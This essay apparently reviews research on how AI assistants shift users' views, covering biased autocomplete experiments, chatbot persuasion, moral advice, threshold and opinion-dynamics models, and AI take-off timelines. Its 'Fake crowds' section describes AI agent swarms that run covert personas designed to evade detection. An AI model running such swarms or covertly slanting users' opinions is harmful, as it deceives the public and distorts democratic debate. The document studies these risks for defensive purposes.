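The best evidence that users adopt a model's leanings comes from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions slanted the suggestions in favor of social media for one group and against it for the other.

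People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and an assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the opposite direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

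Some participants probably accepted suggestions to finish sooner, since the assistant most affected the posts of people who wrote quickly. But it also clearly affected people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

A larger study by the same group, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the AI's arguments alone could explain the effect. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some received short suggestions favouring the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The suggestions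 moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did.

Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 equals 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is close to the 13.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured after a conversation with an AI that was trying to persuade. The comparison is rough because the questions and subjects differed, but it is surprising that a few suggested phrases could shift views almost as much as a quarter of an hour of argument.

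About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of the words it suggested, and their attitudes shifted too. People who reject suggestions that favour tests were probably more sceptical of tests to begin with, which would make an effect in this group harder to find.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a slanted assistant moved towards its side, while those without one did not.

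Writing may change attitudes more than reading does because people infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their views to match it. Or the suggested arguments may be the easiest to recall when people answer the survey. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't distinguish these explanations. Gradual persuasion seems less likely, because Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant's slant showed in people's first sentence.

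### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

Most participants did not notice the slant. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed with it thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of participants in the 2026 study called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

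Warnings did not reduce the effect in the 2026 study. The researchers told some people beforehand that the assistant was biased and others immediately afterwards, and both groups' attitudes shifted as much as those of people who had no warning. Co-author Mor Naaman says of these attempts that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Scientific American).

Warnings did help in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), which used decisions in a medical context. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong, rather than how often it was right, made them less likely to follow its incorrect suggestions and to acquire its bias. Warnings may have worked here because medical suggestions can be plainly wrong, and someone who distrusts one can look at the case again. A person writing about fracking has no obvious way to tell which part of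 their opinion came from the assistant.

### How slanted ordinary answers are

The writing experiments show that people adopt an assistant's slant, but the researchers deliberately made that slant strong. In the 2023 study, 86% of complete suggestions supported the assigned side. Jakesch and colleagues also chose a subject on which few people have entrenched views. An ordinary assistant would probably have a smaller effect. Both studies measured attitudes soon after the writing, so nobody knows how much of the shift lasted.

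Measuring an ordinary assistant's slant takes many realistic requests, because its answers may favor one side in an essay and another in a song lyric. *IssueBench* (2025) provides about 2.5 million such requests by combining 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates based on real users' requests.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models social media posts and arguments that people had written on contested topics, and asked them to improve the posts or draft new ones while keeping the original voice and meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

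Some of this shift may come from a tendency to sound positive rather than from political bias. When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts, it made them more favourable on every topic except atheism, and the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump.

### Conversations with no instruction to persuade

Potter and colleagues also tested the effect of ordinary conversation in an experiment with 935 registered US voters. They assigned 695 of them to discuss Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone. The models favoured Biden whatever the participant's politics. Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

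The change in a candidate's lead can be up to twice the net share of people who moved, because a voter who switches from Trump to Biden changes the lead by two votes, while a neutral voter who settles on Biden changes it by one. A rise of 3.9 points therefore requires a net change among only about 2% to 4% of people. Neutral voters moved most, and 24% of them shifted to Biden. Nearly 20% of Trump's supporters lowered their support for him to some degree.

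The models' leanings may not have caused all of this. Neutral voters moved further when the answers they received favoured Biden more, but the researchers did not randomise how far each answer leaned. Some voters may have learned accurate facts about policies they would have liked anyway. Default influence isn't always a distortion, because even an assistant that informed people perfectly would change some of their views.

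Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, provide a better estimate for policy issues. They compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models looked moderate only because their strong positions on different topics cancelled out. They then randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. On average, the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's own position, about a quarter of the effect in the 2026 persuasion contest. People who knew AI well or followed politics closely were no more resistant than others.

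### Advice on right and wrong

People also ask assistants what they ought to do. Knowledge at Wharton describes a blind comparison in which participants preferred ChatGPT's ethical advice to that of *The New York Times*' ethics columnist 59.6% of the time.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) studied everyday dilemmas with British participants. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. All the advice came from GPT-4o, which argued for either the selfish or the generous choice.

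In the first of the three studies, researchers told some of the 189 participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher. On a 100-point scale, selfish advice led to answers about 13 points more selfish than generous advice did. The supposed author made no clear difference to the answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people first asked an AI adviser about other problems. It gave half of them sensible answers and the rest useless ones, such as recommending daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Participants rated the useless adviser much worse. But when it later gave selfish advice about a dilemma, its users still moved about 18 points towards the selfish option, as did users of the sensible adviser.

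In the third study, 663 people received selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points toward the recommendation, and good reasons had no significantly larger effect. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. The study could detect only a moderate or larger difference between good reasons and none, so good reasons may still help a little.

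Giving reasons had little effect here, whereas in the policy experiments, AI systems that made more claims persuaded people more. This may be because everyone already knows what matters in the case of the laptop and the uncle, while few people know the facts about a typical policy. If a bare recommendation is enough, an assistant could influence moral judgements without arguing. But a person who accepts advice to take the $300 has changed their mind about one sale, which is a much smaller change than coming to value promises less.

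### How small effects could add up

Over a single election, everyday chatbot use probably has a tiny effect on the average attitude. Pew found that 8% of US adults used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. If each of them moved by 3.5 points in the same direction, the average would move by 0.28 points. If 14% of that shift lasted, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' ten-month follow-up, 0.04 points would remain. But Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change an election result.

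Everyday use could change lasting attitudes through many small shifts in the same direction. A campaign usually faces a rival campaign and ends on polling day, while an assistant answers questions every day for years. If everyday use raised the average attitude by 0.05 points a month (an invented figure), the change would be 0.6 points after a year and 6 points after ten, about three times what Edelmann and colleagues estimate for an average adult in a decade.

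Researchers would struggle to observe this. If ratings vary as much as in the hypothetical town of 100 people, an experiment would need more than 4 million people in each group to detect a shift of 0.05 points.

Whether small shifts accumulate is as uncertain for everyday use as it is for deliberate persuasion. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested repeated contact with a biased AI by having people judge whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. Over 300 rounds, they changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and the contact increased their own bias. But people have much more reason to defend a view on abortion than a first impression of some faces, so the result may not carry over to social attitudes.

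### Why a change in wording is weak evidence

AI's influence on culture is easiest to see in language. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft and refine text, and that models favour particular words, tones and rhetorical patterns. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) cites research that finds patterns typical of language models in people's writing and speech.

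When patterns typical of AI appear in writing, the simplest explanation is that an AI wrote some of the text. Speech is better evidence that people have absorbed these patterns, although some speakers may be reading a script an AI drafted.

Even a real change in speech is weak evidence of a change in values. A lecturer can easily start saying "delve" without changing any of her views, and people have long picked up expressions from television and colleagues. But the change does show that people copy language models without meaning to, which is necessary for default influence.

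A shift in words that imply a judgement would be more informative. A person who stops writing "living in sin" and starts writing "living together" may have changed their view of unmarried couples, or may only have learned which phrase is now polite. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites research in which biased suggestions affected how people framed an issue, so assistants could plausibly cause such shifts. Researchers would still need to ask people about their attitudes to know whether those had changed.

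### Whether culture could drift

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which also covers the economy and the state, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue more broadly that culture has always depended on people, who create stories, arguments and customs, choose which ones to pass on, and live with the results. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them therefore tend to spread less well, although this check is slow and often fails. If AI systems produce and select more of what people read and take part in more conversations, ideas could increasingly spread for reasons unrelated to whether they are good for people. This would weaken the check even if no system intended it and no single step looked alarming.

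AI already writes and selects some of what people read, but the rest of the argument is a forecast. The main uncertainty is whether people will keep rejecting ideas that are bad for them. The experiments suggest people reject obvious nonsense more reliably than a plausible slant. Landes and colleagues' participants turned against the advice about sentient laptops. Jakesch and colleagues' participants accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant, but most still called it balanced.

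Users can switch systems if they notice and dislike the leanings of the one they have, but the alternatives may have similar leanings. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families shifted posts in largely similar ways, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same internet text.

But leanings vary, and companies can change them. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested a feature of the social network X in which the chatbot Grok explains posts. Grok's explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights, and the researchers traced this to a single guideline in X's instructions. X could delete that guideline at any time, and another company could write the opposite one.

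If models' leanings change from version to version, much of their influence could cancel out. Suppose 20 successive models each left a lasting shift of 1 point. If they all leaned the same way, the total would be 20 points. If each one's direction were random, the total would typically be 4 or 5 points (about the square root of 20) in either direction. The similarity between model families suggests that the actual total would fall between these two figures.

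A model's output may also shift toward its users' views instead of changing them. Jakesch and colleagues had this problem with their assistant. If a participant argued strongly for the other side, GPT-3's output began to support that side, so the researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. An assistant whose output matched every user's view might leave the average attitude unchanged while making people on both sides more certain.

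A model may gain influence by adapting to its users. Grisold and Schneider simulated 50,000 group discussions and found that a model had more influence when it knew the person's profile, but only if it took a side for or against their view. The simulated people were also language models, so this result is a hypothesis to test on real people.

A model can only adapt to a view the user has revealed. A landlord who asks for a polite letter turning down an unmarried couple will probably get one. Landlords with no firm view who ask what to do may all get similar advice. They are also probably the easiest to influence, as neutral voters were in Potter and colleagues' experiment.

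## How change spreads between people, and what opposes it

A landlord who asks a chatbot whether to accept an unmarried couple will probably also look at what other landlords do. Persuasion experiments leave out this influence because each participant talks to the AI without meeting the others. A population can change much more than its members did in an experiment if everyone who changes leads others to change, or much less if people change their minds but wait for someone else to act first.

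### Waiting for others to act

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) provides the standard model of this waiting. It covers choices between two options, such as whether to join a riot, where the risks and benefits depend on how many others have joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will.

In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one person. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe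 the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

The same reasoning works for any set of thresholds:

share acting in the next step = F(share acting now)

Here F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when the share acting no longer changes.

The table below applies this rule to five groups of 100 people. The group in which everyone has a threshold of 1 is based on an example from Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*.

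| Thresholds | Average threshold | People who end up acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 ... 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 ... 99 | 49.5 | 1 |
| 1 for everyone | 1 | 0 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 12 | 25 | about 4 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 13 | 25 | 100 |

The average threshold predicts the outcome poorly. If everyone has a threshold of 1, each person would act as soon as one other person did, but nobody goes first. The two bell curves have the same average, but the wider one includes a few more people with low thresholds, and they are enough to lead the rest to act.

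An AI's effect on a group like this would depend on whose thresholds it lowered. In the crowd that stopped at one rioter, lowering the thresholds of the 30 most reluctant people by 10 each would add no rioters, but lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1 would lead all 100 to riot. An experiment that measured the average change in thresholds would show an effect 300 times larger in the first case.

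Real people are less precise than this, and Macy and Evtushenko show that imprecision matters. They replaced the fixed threshold with a probability:

chance of acting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(m × (threshold − percentage already acting)))

A smaller m means more random behaviour. At m = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one person in 100 acting has a 45% chance of joining in at each step, so a one-person gap is unlikely to stop the riot for long. Someone with a threshold of 50 has only about a 1 in 18,000 chance. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness made a group's outcome easier to predict, especially in large groups. It could also start a movement in a group where nobody was willing to go first.

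A forecaster therefore needs to know roughly how many people would act early, which surveys rarely measure, but not every person's threshold. Granovetter's original article did not test the model on real groups. He noted that the outcome can depend on who is connected to whom, since people respond to the part of the population they can see. Landlords in one town could all change their behaviour while those in the next town, with similar views, did nothing.

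### Opinions that people hide

Sudden change is also possible when people conceal what they think. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used this to explain why some major revolutions surprised everyone. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. A government can therefore seem unshakeable and then lose its support after a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger. Afterwards the revolution appears inevitable, because many hidden conflicts come into the open at once.

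When people hide their opinions, it is hard to tell how long a change in attitudes took. Suppose private opposition to a rule grows from 30% to 70% over ten years, while only 5% of people admit to it. Then, within a month, most of the opponents speak up. Anyone relying on public statements would conclude that attitudes changed in a month, and if a new AI system came out that month, they would probably credit it with the change. Observers could also overlook an AI's influence, because people talk to chatbots in private and an AI could change many people's attitudes for years before anybody said so in public.

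An AI could also set off such a change without persuading anyone. A chatbot that told Dawes's landlords the survey result would correct their belief about other landlords, but a wrong figure could strengthen that mistaken belief.

Kuran's account is better at explaining surprising changes than at predicting them, because hidden opinions are hard to measure. A society where people hide their dislike of a rule can look just like one where they support it.

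### How large a committed minority has to be

Tipping points are easier to study with trivial conventions than with revolutions. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people for ten online groups of 20 to 30 members. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both members typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched or lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choices and their partner's, and did not know the group's size. Every group soon settled on one name.

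The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the final round. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, the new name caught on only in the group that had one more confederate.

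The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. Earlier estimates of the tipping point had ranged from 10%, in simulations of language, to 40%, in studies of gender conventions at work. Centola and colleagues reproduced their result with a model in which people choose the name they expect to earn the most, based on roughly their last 12 encounters. In the model, longer memories raised the tipping point, but it stayed well below half the group.

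Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure, and several features of their experiment suggest that the figure for social attitudes would be different. Participants had no feelings about what to call the face, and they earned money by agreeing. The confederates never gave in, while real activists get tired or compromise. When the researchers added a bias towards the old convention to their model, the necessary minority grew only slightly, but they did not test this on people.

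The experiment also measured behaviour rather than attitudes. A participant could switch names without preferring the new one, just as a landlord who still disapproves of unmarried couples could start accepting them as tenants because everyone else does. Tipping points are therefore a better reason to expect fast changes in norms than fast changes in private attitudes.

In a large country, a quarter of the population is also a lot of people. Only 8% of US adults told Pew that they had used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, and few of them can have become committed activists as a result. In a small community, a quarter may be only a few people. If ten confederates joined an online group with 30 regular members, they would make up 25% of it.

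### Fake crowds

Centola and colleagues suggest that their findings could apply to governments and organisations that place hidden participants in online communities. AI could make such participants very cheap. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes swarms of AI agents that would run and secretly coordinate thousands of invented personas. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to detect because they repeated one script. Swarm accounts could each write in their own style, post at irregular times, reply to real people and stay in a community for years.

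Schroeder and colleagues' main concern is that a swarm could fake a consensus. Suppose its accounts in a parents' group, a gardening forum and the comments on a local news site all remark that decent landlords don't let to unmarried couples. The accounts seem unrelated, so a reader may conclude that most people think this. Schroeder and colleagues believe this false impression could form within days.

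A fake crowd wouldn't have to change anyone's private attitude, because it would change what people believe about each other. In Granovetter's model, its members would count towards everyone's threshold. The riot that stopped at one person would have spread to all 100 if one fake rioter had joined in.

This is a warning about what could happen, but the measured effects of past operations are much smaller. The best-known case is the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter around the 2016 US election. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Field experiments on online manipulation have also found little or no change in attitudes.

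More recent operations have used AI. Schroeder and colleagues mention deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan and India, and fabricated news outlets that comment on subjects such as climate policy. They don't estimate how many people changed their views as a result, but they point to documented links between hate campaigns and offline harm. An operation can therefore matter without shifting average opinion, if it affects what a few people do.

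Schroeder and colleagues argue that human labour, blunt messages and slow revision limited the Russian campaign, and that language models remove those limits. This is plausible for the quality and amount of text but less convincing for reach, because a swarm still needs real people to see its posts, and posting more does not guarantee a wider audience.

Swarms might also not get much better at changing minds if they choose messages by the response they get. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to test millions of small variations and keep those that work, but acknowledge that this requires measurable feedback. A swarm can count replies and shares, but it can't easily measure whether a reader's attitude has changed. In the petition experiments, the strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures.

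### Gradual influence

Opinions can also spread without a tipping point, as people move part of the way towards those around them. A widely used description of this is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and xᵢ(0) is their starting opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1, so the sum is the weighted average opinion of the people i listens to. Person i's stubbornness is λᵢ. At λᵢ = 1 they never move from their starting opinion, and at λᵢ = 0 they adopt the weighted average.

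Tsirtsis and colleagues used this model to study what happens when an AI edits people's posts. In their version, people respond to their neighbours' edited opinions, f(xⱼ), instead of the real ones, xⱼ. If the AI makes each post slightly more favourable, the edits have an effect in every round, because readers shift a little and write slightly more favourable posts themselves, which the AI also edits.

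A hypothetical network shows how this adds up. Everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI moves each post one-tenth of the way towards 80. The first edit adds 3 points. If λ is 0.3, opinions rise to 52.1 after one round, 53.4 after two and 54.3 after three, and they settle at 55.7. The final shift is therefore almost twice the size of the first edit. For simple cases like this one, Tsirtsis and colleagues derive a formula:

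final shift = first edit × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ) × s)

The strength of the AI's pull, s, is one-tenth in this example.

| Stubbornness (λ) | First edit | Final shift | Rounds until 90% of the shift has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 points | 1.9 points | 3 |
| 0.3 | 3 points | 5.7 points | 5 |
| 0.1 | 3 points | 14.2 points | 11 |

If people are stubborn enough, the network weakens the AI's slant instead of amplifying it. But a round has no fixed length in the model. Five rounds could take an afternoon in a busy group chat or several years among people who rarely discuss the subject, so converting rounds into dates requires separate evidence on how often people influence each other.

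Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran the model on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections. They varied the share of users whose posts an AI edited, using the slant they had measured in Google's Gemma 3. In the simulation on abortion, 40% of users initially leaned in favour and average stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI editing, the average opinion stayed against abortion, but it became more favourable as the AI edited more users' posts. Across simulations with different levels of stubbornness and starting opinions, editing the posts of 60% of users shifted the average opinion by up to 8.9 times the AI's initial slant. The shift was largest when users were easily influenced and almost evenly divided, with the AI on the side of the slight minority.

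The opinion changes in these results were simulated. The network and the AI's edits were real, but the researchers chose the starting opinions and how stubborn people were, and assumed that the model's rule describes how people respond to posts. Other researchers have found support for the original model in experiments with people, but nobody has tested the version with an AI this way. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that testing it would require a large study of users on an actual platform.

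The model also implies that if the AI stopped editing, opinions across the network would return to where they would have been without it, because everyone keeps being drawn back to their starting opinion. Some of the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found ten months after the conversations in their study may have a similar cause. A lasting change would require people's starting opinions to move, which the basic model doesn't allow.

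### Rival persuaders

The simplest form of opposition is another AI that argues for the other side. If two systems are equally persuasive and reach the same people, their effects on the average attitude should roughly cancel. But a company that controls a popular assistant could have far more contact with the public than any rival campaign.

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents an economic model of what a ruling elite would do if persuasion became cheap. The elite wants one of two policies and needs the support of at least half the public to enact it. It can pay to change public opinion, but large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones. The elite also knows that it may want the opposite policy later, because circumstances change.

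With a single elite, every change in opinion it pays for moves the public towards an even split. If 80% of people support the current policy and the elite later wants the other one, it must move opinion by 30 points. If support is already at 50%, it can switch at almost no cost. An even split therefore insures the elite against a later change in what it wants, and cheaper persuasion leads it to create that split sooner. Kunievsky calls this even split polarisation. He doesn't mean that people hold more extreme views or dislike each other more.

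The result is less predictable when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly divided public is then as useful to the next ruler as to the current one, so the current ruler may prefer to build a majority so large that its rival won't find it worth overturning. Suppose the preferred policy is worth 1 to an elite and changing opinion costs k × (change in support)². An elite concerned only with the present would then pay for a change of up to √(1/k).

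| Cost factor k | Largest change worth paying for | Support needed to deter a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 points | 70% |
| 5 | 45 points | 95% |
| 3 | any change needed | impossible |

When persuasion is expensive, a 70% majority is safe, and rivalry can keep a society fairly united. As persuasion gets cheaper, a majority has to be larger to be safe, until no majority is. In Kunievsky's long-run calculations, opinion then moves towards an even split despite the rivalry.

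The model contains no data. It assumes that elites can shift public opinion at a known price, and that opinion then stays where it is until somebody pays to shift it again. The follow-ups to the persuasion experiments are evidence against this second assumption, since most of the effect faded within months. If people drift back towards their earlier views, elites would have to keep paying to keep the public evenly divided, and the division would be worth less as insurance.

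AI might also improve discussion between people. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to prepare for a three-person policy discussion in different ways. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning and how an opponent might think, without arguing for a side. A language model rated their discussions 0.31 standard deviations higher in quality than those of people who had watched an unrelated video. The chatbot group also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them. The study didn't test whether better discussions make people harder to manipulate.

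Grisold and Schneider used language models to simulate groups of people. Their results suggest that a neutral AI would have more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, perhaps because similar people otherwise reinforce each other's views.

### Labels, distrust and adaptation

Many proposals would require labels on AI-written text, but the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite has not shown that labels make the text less persuasive. Tsirtsis and colleagues think a general duty to label AI content could make readers more critical, but say its effect on trust needs more research.

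One likely reason is that a label shows readers who wrote an argument but doesn't rebut it. A post that gives five reasons for a policy still contains them after it is labelled. Labels might work better against fake crowds, because a reader who learns that a hundred enthusiastic neighbours are all software no longer has any evidence of what their neighbours think. But someone running a fake crowd would not label it voluntarily.

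People may respond by trusting less of what they read. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if users suspect that much of what they see online is AI-generated, some will stop taking part or move to closed groups, and others will rely on celebrities and large accounts. This would make both covert and honest persuasion harder, and could slow the spread of accurate information. Some operators might even want the public to discover a swarm, because people would then doubt genuine accounts too.

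Distrust of a source doesn't always reduce its influence, either, as Landes and colleagues found with their useless AI adviser.

Platforms can adapt too. Schroeder and colleagues propose detectors that constantly look for suspicious coordination, simulated attacks to test those detectors before elections, and optional software that warns users about posts likely to come from a swarm. Current detection methods mostly flag accounts that behave too similarly, so a swarm that varies its accounts' behaviour would be harder to find. Requiring proof that a user is human would help, but millions of people lack formal identity documents, and attackers can take over verified accounts. Defenders could use their own AI agents to answer false claims, though Schroeder and colleagues warn that too many such agents would drown out the people they are meant to protect.

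### Laws and institutions

Existing laws offer limited protection against a slanted assistant. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined how European Union law would apply to AI tools that edit or explain posts. The EU's AI Act counts systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, but a tool that improves people's writing has no such purpose. The Act requires labels on AI-generated text only if someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility.

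The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count slightly slanted wording as such a risk, because it is neither illegal nor clearly false. Stronger evidence that slanted edits change opinions or votes might persuade judges, but researchers would need data from the platforms to collect it. According to a report that Tsirtsis and colleagues cite, every platform has withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to support an independent body that would give researchers access to such data.

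Companies can change course much faster than legislatures, and they can introduce a tool as quickly as they can withdraw one. In 2026, LinkedIn withdrew its AI tool for improving posts after offering it for more than two years.

Political institutions also slow change, because they often respond only when public support passes a threshold. In Kunievsky's model, a rise in support from 30% to 45% has no effect on policy, while a rise from 49% to 51% changes it completely. Real legislatures follow this rule less strictly, since they also respond to organised minorities and to how strongly people feel. Even so, attitudes could shift a long way without any visible effect on the law, and a small further shift could then change the law substantially.

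The law can also hold behaviour back after attitudes have changed. If letting to an unmarried couple carries a fine, a landlord who does it alone takes a risk, so most will wait until many others have done it. Repealing the fine would lower every landlord's threshold at once. Landlords who had stopped objecting to unmarried couples years earlier could then start letting to them within weeks, and would appear to have only just changed their minds.

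## What a rapid take-off would alter

A rapid take-off would shorten the capability stage, in which developers advance from today's AI to a far more powerful one. The later stages would not automatically speed up, because people would still have to encounter the system, change their minds and influence each other, and legislatures would still have to vote.

Suppose, using invented figures, that capability takes 24 months, reach another 24 and attitude change 36, one after the other, for a total of 84 months. A take-off that delivers the capability twelve times as fast, in 2 months, shortens the total by only 26%, to 62 months.

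| What speeds up | Capability | Reach | Attitude change | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 24 | 36 | 84 |
| Capability | 2 | 24 | 36 | 62 |
| Capability, without limit | 0 | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Capability and reach | 2 | 2 | 36 | 40 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |

Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that a stage took, and s is how many times faster that stage becomes. The capability stage took 24 of the 84 months, so f is 0.29. If s is 12, the overall speed-up is 1.35, and it cannot exceed 1.4 however large s is.

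In practice, the stages overlap. If attitudes started to change on the day of release, reach and attitude change would happen at the same time, and the take-off would cut the total from 60 months to 38. It would still save 22 months, but that is now more than a third of the 60 months.

In the original example, attitudes take 60 months from release to settle, with or without a take-off. A faster capability stage leaves less warning before release and changes what people experience during those 60 months. If a new generation of AI arrived every 24 months, two or three would appear before attitudes settled. At one every 2 months, there would be 30, and people would make up their minds about one system while already using a very different one.

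### Why progress might be that fast

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The paper estimates that the combined research effort of AI systems, which depends on how capable they are and how many copies companies can run, grows at least 25-fold a year. That growth makes little difference while AI does a small part of the work, but once AI contributed as much as all human researchers, it would soon do most of the research.

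In the paper's model, total research effort must grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. In the conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold, which leaves a wide margin for slow experiments and equipment shortages.

An even faster take-off could come from a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own software and the better AI then improves it further. The loop keeps going only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the software's performance. Otherwise each round gains less than the last, and progress levels off. The paper gives a roughly even chance of a loop that accelerates progress.

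The most detailed story of a rapid take-off is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. During 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain goes from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that beats all humans at everything. The authors thought this progress could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. The slow end of that range would not count as rapid. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

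Even in this scenario, a version of Amdahl's law limits the speed of research. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times as fast. But its progress on algorithms only quadruples, because research needs more than programming.

The evidence from 2026 shows that AI is contributing to AI research, but it does not show a take-off. OpenAI's agents can do 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone. If they finished those tasks instantly and the rest took as long as before, a researcher who worked only on tasks of this length would finish them about 1.9 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller, since research also involves longer tasks and waiting for experiments. The 46% figure doesn't measure how much AI research has sped up overall, so it can't show whether a feedback loop has begun.

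### How long society would have to react

According to Forethought's paper, people would probably be among the slowest parts of an accelerated world. In its thought experiment, the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years, so the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. If technology sped up this much and people did not, the paper suggests, living through that decade would be like living through the original century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

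The century's developments included feminism, decolonisation and environmentalism as well as antibiotics and computers. The paper gives two reasons to doubt that a century of attitude change would fit into ten years: human thinking and learning are hard to speed up, and many political institutions have rigid schedules.

The paper answers a similar objection about technology well. Overall progress depends on the average field rather than the slowest, so mathematics and computing could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. This answer doesn't apply to attitudes, because they change in stages and a delay in one stage holds up the next. A landlord has to encounter the system before it can persuade her, and she has to change before her neighbours can copy her.

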